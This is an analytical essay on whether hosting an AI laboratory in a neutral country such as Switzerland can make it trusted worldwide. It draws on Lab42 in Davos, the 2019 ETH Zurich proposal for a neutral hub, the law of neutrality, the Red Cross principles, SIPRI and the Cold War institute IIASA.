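# Can a neutral country make an AI laboratory trustworthy? Neutrality, capture and service to humanity

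## The proposal for an AI laboratory in a neutral country

Lab42 is an artificial intelligence laboratory in Davos, a Swiss mountain resort of about 11,000 inhabitants. It opened in July 2022, and its founder and the town's mayor presented it as an answer to a political problem as much as a scientific one. A few companies and governments, especially in the United States and China, do the leading work in AI, and people elsewhere have to live with the results but have little say in them. Switzerland is permanently neutral, meaning it is committed to staying out of all wars between other states. Since 2019 a few Swiss researchers and officials have argued that a laboratory there could work for all of humanity, and that the rest of the world would have good reason to trust it.

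### Lab42 and its backers

According to Swissinfo's *A 'neutral' hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*, the scientists in Davos wanted to work out the principles of human intelligence and use them to build an AI that serves humanity "instead of autocratic governments or big interest groups". Philipp Wilhelm, the mayor, called for a "third AI research pole" that would be neither a corporation nor a state enterprise. He said the world lacked a "neutral, independent and humanistic approach".

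The founder, a Zurich neuroscientist named Pascal Kaufmann, also wanted to make Europe more competitive. He told Swissinfo that once researchers knew the principle of intelligence, Europe would be able to "compete with China and the United States". This aim is hard to reconcile with neutrality, since neither Beijing nor Washington would have any special reason to trust a laboratory that exists to help a rival region compete. The laboratory's academic partnership with the University of Applied Sciences of Graubünden, the canton in which Davos lies, had local aims as well. Switzerland Global Enterprise reported that these included making the canton more competitive and more attractive to technology start-ups.

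The laboratory's scientific work centred on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published in 2019 as a kind of intelligence test for algorithms. Each of its 1,000 tasks gives a few examples of a pattern, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new case, so a program cannot rely on having seen thousands of similar problems. People solve about 80 percent of the tasks on average, according to Academia Raetica's *How do we teach AI to think?* (2024); in early 2023 the best programs solved about 20 percent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later version of the test, reports that Lab42 ran two international contests on the puzzles, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. The laboratory invited the winners to Davos to join its research. At the time it employed a dozen researchers and had received around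 100 visiting scientists and partners. Kaufmann thought that a real breakthrough would take hundreds of thousands of people.

In 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a new body that Chollet had co-founded, took over the contest from Lab42 and offered more than $1 million in prizes. Its report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), thanks the Lab42 team for a smooth handover. The best scores had stayed near 34 percent until early that year. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) recounts that they rose during the 2024 contest and that, shortly after it closed, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model did remarkably well in private testing. Lab42's founders deserve some credit for saying that simply enlarging the existing systems would not solve the puzzles, since *ARC-AGI-2* draws much the same lesson from the 2024 results. But o3 came from a large American company, and the Davos laboratory was supposed to be an alternative to such companies.

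The laboratory relies on donations. Swissinfo named several public bodies as donors, including Swiss cantons and the municipality of Davos. It also named the motor manufacturer Maxon and the banks UBS and GKB. Kaufmann did not disclose the names of the other private backers.

The Mindfire Foundation, a non-profit founded in 2017, operates Lab42. Wilhelm therefore describes the laboratory's legal form correctly. It is neither a corporation nor a state enterprise, though it takes money from companies and public authorities. The foundation has a sister company, Mindfire AG, founded in July 2019, whose purpose, according to Mindfire's *AI for science*, is "to gamify AI". Together, the two call themselves the Mindfire Group.

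A copy of the commercial register entry from June 2026, onlineinfo.ch's *Mindfire Stiftung*, lists Kaufmann as president of the foundation's board and its managing director, with the right to sign for the foundation alone. The two other current board members can sign only jointly. The foundation's registered purpose is research into AI, including the artificial reproduction of intelligence "zum Wohle des Menschen" (for the good of human beings). The entry permits the foundation to hold patents and licences and to buy stakes in companies. It contains no commitment to neutrality and no rule about whose money the foundation may accept.

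Lab42's launch statement (2022) quoted the ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger, who praised the lab for setting up an independent advisory board and an internal ethics team. The board can only advise, though, and the founder has the power to bind the foundation. Nothing here suggests that any donor has steered the research, but a sceptic would have little evidence to rule it out, since some donors are anonymous and one man holds the two chief offices.

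The laboratory still exists. In December 2025 its research director, Rolf Pfister, wrote in the Davoser Zeitung (2025) that Lab42 was working on a new generation of AI whose actions would always serve the good of humanity. A note beside the article described its approach as oriented towards the common good and "Swiss values" and invited supporters to get in touch. Pfister also pointed to AlpineAI, a company that grew out of Mindfire and builds models for municipalities and the health sector. The register listed the foundation as active in June 2026, and Academia Raetica, the regional research association, lists Lab42 at its original villa. None of these sources gives a current number of staff, a budget or a research result, and there is no sign that Lab42 has become a third pole.

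### The 2019 proposal from ETH Zurich

Three years before Lab42 opened, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger (2019) of the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich made a more careful case. They began with the concentration of AI research. A few large technology companies had the computing power, the data and the salaries to attract the best researchers, and public institutions were falling behind. Governments had begun to treat AI as a strategic resource and to shield it from rivals. Fischer and Wenger warned that societies without a strong AI sector would come to depend economically on a few foreign companies and politically on decisions made elsewhere. They also feared a race to the bottom, in which states or companies that believe moving first gives them an advantage deploy immature systems and cause accidents.

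Their remedy was a "politically neutral, international, and interdisciplinary hub for basic AI research". It would have four functions:

- It would do fundamental research at a level that could attract the best people from anywhere, and would look beyond deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, to other approaches and to neuroscience.
- It would study and help to manage the risks of AI, both technical failures and harm to society, with scholars from the humanities and social sciences taking part.
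- It would help to develop norms and good practice for the use of AI, with its researchers as consultants to international bodies, so that a few powerful actors could not write the rules alone.
- It would train master's and doctoral students, who would take what they had learned to other organisations.

The proposed hub has little in common with Lab42 except its location in Switzerland. Its members would be states, and any state could join. Each would contribute according to its means, in money or in kind, and all members would have access to the results. Fischer and Wenger suggested a link to the United Nations like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which runs its own affairs but reports to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

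They expected a "coalition of the willing" to start the project and insisted that it include states from several regions from the outset. They warned that other countries might otherwise see the hub as one region's attempt to get ahead, and stay away. So they evidently did not think that locating the hub in Switzerland would be enough to make it trusted. In their design, much of the trust comes from the mixed membership, which would help just as much if the hub were in a country that was not neutral.

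Fischer and Wenger gave several reasons for choosing Switzerland, and neutrality was only one of them. Switzerland hosts a large part of the United Nations, lies outside the European Union, is politically stable and has long experience of bringing governments, companies and civil society together. It had made a special effort to keep military research out of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It also has two strong technical universities, a lively start-up scene and the offices of large technology companies. Like any other state, a neutral one has interests, and Fischer and Wenger were open about what Switzerland would gain. It could advertise itself as a research location and contribute to global norms in a way that reflected its own "values and interests". In a shorter version for the Diplomatic Courier that June, they made the same case and complained of an isolationist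 tendency in the race between states, which they thought ran counter to openness in research.

Similar ideas were circulating in 2019. *Making Sense of AI*, published that year by the Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus, proposed creating a scientific panel on AI within the United Nations, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and strengthening Geneva as a "neutral digital governance hub". The panel would assess AI research rather than build anything, so it would need little of what a laboratory requires.

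By early 2023 Fischer had grown more cautious. She told Swissinfo that she still considered Switzerland a credible host, but that cooperation on AI had become harder as global competition intensified. She cited the new American export controls aimed at China's semiconductor industry. The 2019 paper had mentioned export limits only as something governments were deliberating. The change matters because a laboratory open to all states would need equipment that one of those states now denies to another.

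### The summit of 2027

A global summit in Geneva will test Switzerland's claim to be a natural meeting place for AI policy. President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi in February 2026 that the city would host the next in a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. Federal Councillor Albert Rosti called Geneva "the natural home for this work" in a speech covered by NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of CERN, in charge of preparations. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has promised that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal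 Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The announcement's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and it does not use the word "neutrality".

The Swiss disagree about how much neutrality matters. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarises a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, which are not a representative sample. Neutrality was among the strengths that contributors named most often, but some regarded it as a diplomatic posture and preferred to speak of "structural credibility", which a country earns through durable institutions such as its financial regulator, central bank and federal system. On that view, foreign governments trust Swiss institutions because those institutions have a record of doing what they say, much more than because Switzerland stays out of other countries' wars.

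### Compute, dependence and capture

Contributors to the same consultation said that Switzerland lacks production-grade computing power certified for private or regulated work, and they wanted alternatives to a small number of dominant providers. Computing power, or "compute", here means the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train and run AI models. Switzerland does have a large research supercomputer, Alps. Researchers use it to train models, and a Swiss-backed network called ICAIN gives partners access to such machines, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026).

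How much compute a neutral laboratory needs depends on its purpose. A dozen researchers studying puzzles can manage with modest resources, but a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, requires far more. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, one of several plans for a large joint European laboratory, proposes €35 billion over three years to secure competitive computing infrastructure. If a neutral laboratory is to offset the influence of the United States and China, as Wilhelm hoped, it presumably has to build frontier models, or at least keep close enough to them to understand them, and it will need a source of chips to do so.

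This is a case of dependence, in which an institution relies on a supplier, funder or state that could seriously harm it by withdrawing. Dependence is common and often harmless. A hospital depends on its electricity company, but the company doesn't run the hospital. Capture is the lasting redirection of an institution from its stated purpose to the interests of an outside party. A laboratory that buys all its chips from one American company is dependent on that company. If it gradually drops research that the company or its government dislikes, and keeps doing so, it has been captured. Dependence makes capture possible because the supplier, funder or state can threaten to withdraw, but it may never make that threat.

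Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a new institute to study AI companies and regulators, cites two institutions that had no neutral host. The United States dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years, and Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Oxford's institute was dependent on the university but not captured by it, since the university closed it rather than redirecting it to another purpose. The paper adds that bodies dependent on industry money drift towards consensus. To protect the new institute, it proposes an endowment that the funder can never take back, its own governing body and a location well away from any political capital. None of these requires a neutral country, and an institute that only studies AI needs far less compute than one that builds it.

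### The five premises

Neither Lab42 nor Fischer and Wenger set out the whole argument that locating a laboratory in a neutral country can make it one that people everywhere can trust. The argument needs five premises. The first uses the term "host state", which means the country where an institution has its seat and whose law applies to it.

1. **An institution takes on the neutrality of its host state.** This is false if members, staff, funders or suppliers can tie the institution to one side of a conflict while its host state remains neutral.
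2. **It can therefore refuse the demands of states.** This is false if a powerful state, or the host state itself, can do the institution enough harm to make it give way.
3. **It can also refuse the demands of companies and donors.** This is false if the institution could not survive the loss of a particular supplier or donor and acts accordingly.
4. **An institution that refuses both will serve humanity.** This is false if an institution can be free of outside masters and still serve its founder or its staff, or pursue a mistaken idea of what humanity needs.
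5. **Outsiders can tell that all this is so.** This is false if a captured laboratory and a faithful one would look the same from outside.

The conclusion can be true even if the argument fails. If Swiss neutrality does not extend to an institution in Davos or Geneva, the institution might still resist governments because a treaty protects it or because it has its own money. People would then be right to trust it, but the same laboratory could have been built in a country that was not neutral. The problem is different if the fifth premise fails. Even if a laboratory were entirely independent and devoted to its purpose, a government in Beijing or Washington that could not check this would be reasonable to treat it like any other foreign laboratory.

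## What neutrality means for a state and for an institution

The argument for a neutral laboratory starts from the premise that an institution takes on the neutrality of its host state. Testing this premise requires knowing a neutral state's obligations, which are old, few and almost entirely military.

### The law of neutrality

Most of the written law dates from October 1907, when a peace conference at The Hague adopted a set of treaties on war. The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), which covers war on land, makes a neutral state's territory inviolable. In return, the state must keep the war off that territory. It must not let the states at war move troops or munitions across it, recruit soldiers on it or set up military radio stations there, and it must intern foreign troops who take refuge there. The *Convention Concerning the Rights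 and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907) adds that a neutral government must not supply warships, ammunition or other war material to either side.

Both treaties largely leave private business alone. A neutral state need not stop companies from exporting arms to a belligerent, or stop belligerents from using private telegraph cables. If it restricts either, it must apply the restriction to both sides. The two treaties mention science only once, in a clause that lets warships on purely religious, scientific or philanthropic missions stay longer in a neutral port.

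The closest thing to a rule for a computing company is a sentence in the land-war convention about the owners of cables and radio equipment. If they restrict its use, the neutral state must ensure that they treat both belligerents alike. A lawyer might try to extend this duty to a data centre that rents out computing power, but it would apply only in wartime.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Clarity and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022) describes the narrow scope of the law of neutrality. The law applies to armed conflicts between states, not to civil wars, and a UN Security Council decision can suspend it. It covers a cyber operation only during a war between states, and only if the operation amounts to direct military action and a state is responsible for it. Belligerents may not use installations on neutral territory for such an operation. Switzerland would therefore have to act if a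 foreign army used a Davos laboratory's computers to attack its enemy. But the competition between the United States and China over AI is not a war, so the law does not apply to it.

The law of neutrality is also awkward for the proposal because its duties fall on governments, so the more independent a laboratory is of the Swiss state, the less the law applies to it. If the Swiss state ran the laboratory and gave one belligerent software that counted as war material, Switzerland would break the rule against supplying it. Switzerland would break neither treaty if a private foundation sold the same software to the same army. Swiss legislation is stricter, because the War Materiel Act bars exports of war material to countries involved in an international armed conflict, but parliament can amend that act.

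### Permanent neutrality and neutrality policy

Any state can stay neutral in a particular war unless an alliance obliges it to fight. The United States declared itself neutral in the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. Switzerland's permanent neutrality commits it in advance to staying neutral, whoever is fighting. The European powers recognised this status in 1815, and Austria declared its own permanent neutrality in 1955. According to the Swiss Federal Council, these are the only two states whose permanent neutrality international law recognises. Ireland's neutrality is a policy with no such legal basis.

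Even in peacetime, a permanently neutral state must avoid commitments that would draw it into a later war. Switzerland therefore cannot join NATO, whose members promise to help one another if attacked, and its military cooperation agreements give it the right to suspend them. Despite the name, Switzerland may give up its permanent neutrality at any time without anyone's permission.

Neutrality policy goes beyond these legal duties and covers whatever a government does to convince other states that it will stay out of their wars. The Federal Council compares the law to the nucleus of an atom and the policy to the electrons around it. Sanctions, the expulsion of diplomats and the hosting of international organisations all fall under the policy. Early in the Cold War, Swiss governments extended neutrality to trade, finance and membership of international bodies, then gradually narrowed it again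 from about 1960.

Inviting a neutral AI laboratory to Davos or Geneva would be a policy decision, and a later government could withdraw its support without breaking any treaty. Switzerland also does not claim to be neutral in its opinions, and its government condemned the Russian invasion of Ukraine from the first day. Even a laboratory that copied Switzerland exactly would therefore not be neutral about values, and supporters of Lab42 who speak of "Swiss values" evidently do not want it to be.

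### The Red Cross principles

The best evidence for the first premise comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private body in Geneva that visits prisoners and organises relief in wartime. In 1965 the Red Cross movement proclaimed seven principles, based on an earlier text by the Swiss jurist Jean Pictet, who later wrote a commentary on them. Four of the principles bear on a neutral laboratory:

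- **Humanity** is the purpose, which is to prevent and relieve suffering.
- **Impartiality** means helping people according to their need, whatever their nationality, race, religion, class or politics.
- **Neutrality** means taking no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies.
- **Independence** means being free to follow these principles whatever governments, pressure groups or donors may want.

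An institution can have any one of these without the rest. A bank that lends to both sides in a war on the same terms is neutral, but it lends to those who can repay and has no humanitarian purpose. An army hospital that treats the worst wounds first, including those of enemy soldiers, is impartial, though it belongs to one side and obeys that side's commanders. A newspaper with a large endowment can be independent and still campaign for one side to win. A government agency that feeds the refugees of an allied country acts out of humanity, but a minister chooses the country for political reasons.

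Among the Red Cross principles, Pictet treats humanity as the end and neutrality and independence as means to it, because they give all parties enough confidence to let the Red Cross work. A laboratory's neutrality would likewise be valuable only for what it allowed the laboratory to do.

Pictet also comes close to asserting the first premise when he writes that the ICRC has "a solid base" for its work as an intermediary because its members and principal staff come from a permanently neutral country. The land-war convention gives this some legal support, because it treats the nationals of a state outside the war as neutral persons. But that status depends on a person's nationality, wherever their employer is based. Fischer and Wenger wanted their hub to attract the best researchers from anywhere, so many of its staff would be American, Chinese or German. The status is also easy to keep, since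 a Swiss citizen living at home could lend money or sell supplies to one belligerent and still count as neutral under the convention.

Even the ICRC needs more than Swiss nationality to be neutral. Pictet describes how it also deals with governments on equal terms without judging their legitimacy. As a rule, it does not publicly accuse a belligerent of breaking the law, because it needs that belligerent's permission to reach the victims. This reticence can also do harm, and the ICRC's silence in 1942 about the Nazi persecution of the Jews is the hardest case.

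A neutral laboratory would face a similar choice. Suppose researchers at Fischer and Wenger's hub, which was meant to study the risks of AI, found that a system used by the Chinese army or an American company was dangerous. Publishing the finding would draw them into a political controversy, but telling only the developer, as the ICRC might, would leave people elsewhere exposed to a danger the laboratory knew about. Most people who want a laboratory to serve humanity would presumably want it to publish, which would mean giving up neutrality in the Red Cross sense.

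### Neutrality of intention and neutrality of effect

Someone who publishes a finding without wanting to help either side may still help one of them. Philosophers have debated such cases mostly when discussing the liberal state, which is supposed not to favour one religion or way of life over another. Neutrality of intention requires only that an actor not aim to favour anyone, whereas neutrality of effect also requires that the results not favour anyone.

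In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treats neutrality as helping or hindering the parties equally. He distinguishes comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything relevant to the conflict, from narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties would not want if there were no conflict. A country that sells grain to one belligerent and nothing to the other might be neutral in the narrow sense, because people need grain in peacetime too, but not in the comprehensive sense if the grain keeps an army fighting.

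Later writers mostly stopped requiring neutral policies to have equal effects. In a 1989 article on liberal neutrality, Will Kymlicka distinguished neutrality in a policy's consequences from neutrality in its justification and defended the latter. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that neutrality of effect is impracticable because any set of basic institutions will help some ways of life flourish more than others.

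Swiss policy during the war in Ukraine shows that a rule intended to be neutral can harm one side more than the other. Switzerland refused to let Germany and Denmark pass Swiss-made war material on to Ukraine, and it rejected requests for helmets and bulletproof vests for Ukrainian soldiers. The same rules applied to Russia, but they did more harm to Ukraine because the requests came from Ukraine's supporters.

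A laboratory that treats everyone alike can still give the most help to those who already own the most compute. Suppose a laboratory, intending to be neutral, publishes everything it discovers to everyone at the same moment, and it finds a training method that makes every chip do the work of two. A company with 100,000 chips can now do what used to take 200,000, and a university with 100 chips can do what used to take 200. The ratio between them is still a thousand to one, but the gap, measured in old chips, has grown from 99,900 to 199,800. If some dangerous or lucrative capability takes the equivalent of 150,000 old chips, the company can now reach it and the university still cannot.

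Publishing another kind of discovery might favour someone else. A finished model that runs on a single computer could be very useful to a university in Nairobi but of little use to a company that already has a better one. A test for dangerous behaviour would mainly help whoever was willing to use it. So open publication has no fixed effect on the balance of power, and the laboratory would have to examine each result to tell whom publishing it would favour.

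Under Raz's narrow sense of neutrality, the laboratory could publish the training method, since companies and governments would want more efficient training even if they had no rivals. Under his comprehensive sense, publishing it would count as helping the larger side. The laboratory could try to offset that help by giving poorer institutions computing time or by delaying some publications. This would resemble the Red Cross idea of impartiality, which Pictet illustrates with a man who gives both of his leftover pieces of bread to a hungry traveller and none to one who has eaten. But the laboratory would then be deciding who ought to gain, and those who lost by its decision could fairly call it partial.

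Neutral intentions may be enough between a state and its own citizens. A citizen can accept a law that works against her if the reasons for it were fair and she had a vote. The Chinese or American government has no such relation to a laboratory in Switzerland. It cares mainly about whether its rival will come out ahead, which the laboratory's good intentions will not settle.

### Three ways to take on a host's neutrality

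A laboratory might still acquire some of its host's neutrality in three ways: through a legal duty, through the host's reputation, or because no great power has sovereignty over the place where it works. Zurich is a good place to test these because several technology companies share the same neutral host state there. Google has a large engineering site, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened offices, and the Chinese company Huawei has run a research centre.

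A legal duty would be the strongest link between a state's neutrality and a laboratory's conduct, but the Hague conventions do not create one. Google's engineers in Zurich must obey Swiss law, including its export controls, but otherwise they may work on whatever their employer chooses. Switzerland could pass a law requiring a laboratory to treat all countries alike. The duty would then come from that law rather than from Swiss neutrality, and Norway, a NATO member, could pass the same law.

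A neutral host's reputation varies with the audience. The Swiss Federal Council found in 2022 that views of Swiss neutrality were largely favourable, if not very detailed, in Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. In Europe and the English-speaking countries, neutrality was less well understood and the prevailing view was negative. Being based in Switzerland might therefore help a laboratory to recruit members in Africa or Asia but do little for it in Washington. It does little for the companies in Zurich, because American and Chinese officials know who owns Huawei and Google and have no reason to consider the other country's researchers there neutral. A Swiss location may mislead outsiders who do not know the owner, as it misled the foreign customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss cipher machine company that the American and German intelligence services secretly controlled.

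The **absence of a great power as sovereign** is the most substantial of the three. The United States cannot send its police into a laboratory in Davos or change the law under which it operates. This gives Google's site in Zurich little protection, because the American government can give orders to the parent company in California, which can pass them on to Zurich. For a laboratory with no foreign parent, it is a real advantage. But the advantage does not come from neutrality, since a laboratory in Norway, a NATO member, would have it too. Neutrality adds something only if it makes a small state less willing than an ally would be to act on a great power's wishes.

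The first premise therefore holds only in a much weaker form. Switzerland's neutrality does not make a laboratory there neutral. Some countries may be more receptive to the laboratory, and if it has no foreign owner, it is beyond the direct legal reach of the great powers. It can lose both advantages if someone outside the host state controls it. Member states can have the same effect as owners. CERN, for example, ended its cooperation with Russia because its member states decided it should.

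### Swiss neutrality since 2022

A host country's neutrality can also change after an institution has settled there. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland adopted only the European Union sanctions that concerned the annexation itself, and took steps to stop people from using Swiss territory to evade the rest. It chaired the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that year and wanted both sides to accept it as a mediator.

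On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Switzerland's Federal Council decided to adopt the EU's first packages of sanctions in full. Peter (2022), in *Questions over Swiss neutrality*, calls this a clear departure from the earlier stance. Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister and that year's president of the Confederation, defended the decision by saying that "playing into the hands of an aggressor is not neutral". The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs maintains in *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* that the decision did not alter Swiss neutrality in any way, because Switzerland still favoured neither side militarily.

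Switzerland's sanctions against Russia were legally compatible with its neutrality, because the Hague conventions do not forbid economic sanctions. Switzerland kept to its military duties by closing its airspace to military flights for either side. It also declined to follow the EU in banning certain Russian broadcasters, because it thought a ban incompatible with freedom of expression. But a neutral laboratory would want to be trusted by governments that interpret the conventions differently from Switzerland. Nine members of the G20 group of large economies, including China, India and Brazil, had adopted no sanctions by October 2022.

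The sanctions would also affect a laboratory directly, because a Swiss foundation has to obey Swiss sanctions. If they covered advanced software or technical help, a laboratory that had promised its results to everyone would have to exclude people in the sanctioned country. It would then be taking part in economic measures against one side of a war, even though its host was still legally neutral.

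Opponents of the sanctions tried to prevent a repetition through a popular initiative, a Swiss procedure by which citizens can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* summarises the text. It would have made several changes:

- The constitution would have described Swiss neutrality as perpetual and armed.
- Switzerland could not have joined a military alliance, or cooperated with one unless it was under attack or an attack was imminent.
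- It could not have taken part in military conflicts between other countries or imposed sanctions on states at war. United Nations sanctions, and measures to stop people from evading the sanctions of others, would have been exceptions.
- It would have had to use its neutrality in its work as a mediator.

The vote took place on 27 September 2026. Fakti's *Swiss Foreign Minister Ruled Out Rejecting Neutrality After Referendum* reports that 70.15 percent voted against and 29.85 percent in favour, on a turnout of 47.06 percent, and that none of the 26 cantons had a majority in favour. The Swiss People's Party was the only major party to support the proposal. Its former leader, the billionaire Christoph Blocher, spent 2 million francs on the campaign, according to Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*.

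Cassis, still foreign minister, said that the result was not a vote against neutrality. He is probably right, since neutrality remains popular. Voters rejected a fixed definition of it. The Korea Times' *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation* (2026) reports his view that the government can keep deciding on sanctions case by case. This flexibility may be good for Switzerland, but it is a drawback for a laboratory that wants to tell foreign partners what its host will do in ten years.

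A yes vote would not have solved the problem either. Business Standard reports that Moscow urged the Swiss to support the initiative. Its supporters wanted a rule that treated all belligerents alike, but that rule would have immediately helped Russia. Some European governments would have thought less of Swiss neutrality as a result.

### SIPRI and Sweden's entry into NATO

Sweden offers a more drastic test, because it has given up neutrality altogether. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes widely used figures on military spending, arms transfers and nuclear weapons. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, proposed the institute in 1964 to mark 150 years of Swedish peace, and it opened in 1966 after parliament decided to establish it. It is an independent foundation. The government pays a substantial part of its costs through an annual grant, appoints its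 board and director, and in 2022 chose a former prime minister, Stefan Löfven, to chair the board. Other funders support particular projects.

Sweden, SIPRI's host, was neutral when the institute opened but moved away from neutrality in stages. After the Cold War, according to the Swiss Federal Council, it began to describe itself as non-aligned, meaning that it belonged to no military alliance but no longer promised neutrality. In 2009 it joined a Nordic defence arrangement, which in the Federal Council's view ended its neutrality for good. It applied to join NATO in 2022 and became a member in March 2024. If SIPRI's credibility had come from Sweden's neutrality, that credibility should have suffered at one of these points.

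SIPRI's credibility does not seem to have suffered much since Sweden joined NATO. Journalists, researchers and officials inside and outside the alliance still cite its figures. This is limited evidence, because two and a half years is a short time and officials may quote a figure simply because it suits them. But the figures should have kept their value, because SIPRI compiles them from open sources and explains its methods. A sceptic in Moscow or Delhi can check how it arrived at a number, whatever Sweden has promised its allies.

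Swedish neutrality may still have mattered in 1966, when SIPRI was new. The institute had no record yet, and being based in a neutral country probably helped persuade people from both Cold War blocs to take it seriously. By 2024 it had been publishing for more than half a century. A new AI laboratory would also start without a record, and it would find it harder to build one, since outsiders can check a table of arms sales much more easily than they can check what a laboratory does with its models.

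## IIASA, a research institute between the Cold War blocs

The closest precedent for a neutral AI laboratory is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which occupies a former palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Systems analysis means using mathematical models to study problems with many interacting parts, such as a country's energy supply or the pollution of a river. Scientific organisations from twelve countries, seven on the Western side of the Cold War and five in the Soviet bloc, founded the institute in October 1972. The American government stopped supporting it ten years later. Its history is therefore a test of the second premise, that an institution in a neutral country can refuse the demands of states.

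*Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) gives a detailed history of IIASA. McDonald worked at the institute, so he may be too kind to it. He also relied mostly on American documents and therefore knows more about American reasons than Soviet ones.

### American and Soviet aims

The idea for IIASA came from the White House. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson wanted more peaceful contact with the Soviet bloc. His policy of bridge-building, which also included easier trade and export credits, grew out of the older policy of containing the Soviet Union until its system broke up or softened. Johnson asked McGeorge Bundy, his former national security adviser and then president of the Ford Foundation, to explore setting up an East-West institute. Bundy's Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and the son-in-law of the Soviet premier,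 Aleksei Kosygin.

After his first round of talks, Bundy circulated a report that argued for the institute only on its scientific merits and did not mention bridge-building. American officials also avoided the subject in public until the founding, though some privately told the New York Times that they hoped the institute would help to liberalise the communist systems. The United States had thus proposed the institute as part of its foreign policy but preferred not to say so.

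The Soviet government wanted to learn American management methods, and it would have welcomed anything that raised the standing of East Germany, which the United States did not recognise. McDonald thinks it helped that the two sides wanted different things, because each could give the other something without losing much itself.

East Germany was also the main obstacle. In June 1968 the Soviets, Poles and East Germans stayed away from a first meeting of experts in England because of tension over Berlin. Gvishiani later added that East German participation had become too big an issue. The invasion of Czechoslovakia by the Soviet Union and its allies that August had no evident effect on the talks. The negotiators solved the German problem by making the institute nongovernmental. Its members would be academies and similar bodies, so an East German academy could join without any government having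 to recognise East Germany.

### Rules to stop either bloc from taking over

IIASA's nongovernmental form was partly a fiction. In a 1992 talk reprinted in IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*, Howard Raiffa, the Harvard professor who became the first director, recalled that nobody was very clear what "nongovernmental" meant, since governments were going to pay. The American contribution went from the National Science Foundation, a government agency, through the private National Academy of Sciences to IIASA in Laxenburg. But the form had one important effect. Unlike CERN, a treaty organisation whose members are states, IIASA had a charter that no government had signed, so a government could stop paying without automatically ending its country's membership.

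IIASA's planned budget was $3 million a year. The United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third, and the other members would share the rest equally, which came to about $100,000 each once there were twelve founders. The negotiators considered charging each country according to its means, but even East Germany and Poland, which expected to pay less that way, preferred the simpler formula. The institute thus relied on two rival governments for two-thirds of its money, with neither providing more than a third.

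The voting rules gave each bloc a veto. A draft charter of October 1971 let the Council, the governing body, decide by simple majority, but only with three-quarters of the founding members, or nine of the twelve. To act, the seven Western founders needed at least two of the five Eastern founders, who in turn needed at least four Western ones. The two superpowers also divided the top posts, with Gvishiani as chairman of the Council and Raiffa as director. In practice, the Council has made nearly all its decisions by consensus.

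Hiring was harder to settle. The Soviet bloc wanted national quotas and a strong say in who came from each country, while the Western members wanted to leave all hiring to the director. The West largely got its way, but two-thirds of the researchers had to come from member countries, and each member could have at least one researcher chosen from its own nominees. For the first few years, Raiffa had to choose Soviet researchers from a list supplied by Moscow, which could add names if he found nobody acceptable. The restricted list was gone by the end of his three-year term, partly because governments had noticed that unqualified people did not last and brought nothing useful home.

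The institute also avoided subjects that might interest an army. It did no secret research and nothing on military strategy, so it had few secrets for spies to steal. Raiffa never even locked his office. He preferred long-range problems because governments seemed less likely to interfere in them, and he kept a group working on pure method so that the institute could fall back on that work if they did. The Council was even more cautious, and in 1974 it rejected a summer exercise on the economics of deep-sea mining because the subject was too close to negotiations on the law of the sea.

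The Eastern members and the Japanese wanted to approve publications in advance. The institute instead agreed to print a disclaimer on each one that it was the independent view of its authors. This was a simple and clever solution, since a government that disliked a paper could point to the disclaimer instead of suppressing the paper.

Some of the safeguards slowed the institute down. Every cheque that Raiffa signed also needed the signature of his Soviet deputy, who was often in Moscow. With Bundy's help, Raiffa obtained a discretionary fund from the Ford Foundation. He spent from this fund first and then asked the Council to replenish it, which it always did. The institute was designed to balance East and West, but in its first years it could act quickly only because an American foundation provided this money.

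### Why the institute went to Austria

The Americans did not want the institute in Vienna, and for several years their negotiators pressed for London or Paris. Western officials and scholars told Bundy that neutral cities lacked the intellectual resources of those two capitals. In 1969 his team sent a questionnaire to academics it hoped to recruit, and Vienna ranked very low in the replies. McDonald cites only four replies, but other evidence supports this finding.

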